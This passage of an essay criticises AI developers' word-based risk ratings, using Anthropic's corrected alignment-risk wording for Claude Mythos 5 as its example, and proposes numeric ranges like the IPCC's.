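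The drawback is that the same word can describe a probability, an amount of harm or an overall risk, and nobody can add or multiply these ratings without guessing what they mean. Mowshowitz complains that without strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium", the final rating will inevitably be a matter of feel. A single word also can't distinguish a higher risk from a less certain one. SiliconANGLE accurately reported that Anthropic had raised the risk level to "low", but a reader could easily conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

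Mistakes are also harder to notice when risk is rated in words instead of numbers. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5, whose executive summary had called the alignment risk "low" while the body called it "very low". On the scale above, those ratings differ by a factor of ten. Anthropic could keep its words and print a range beside each one, as the IPCC does, even if the range for "low" had to be as wide as 0.1% to 1%.
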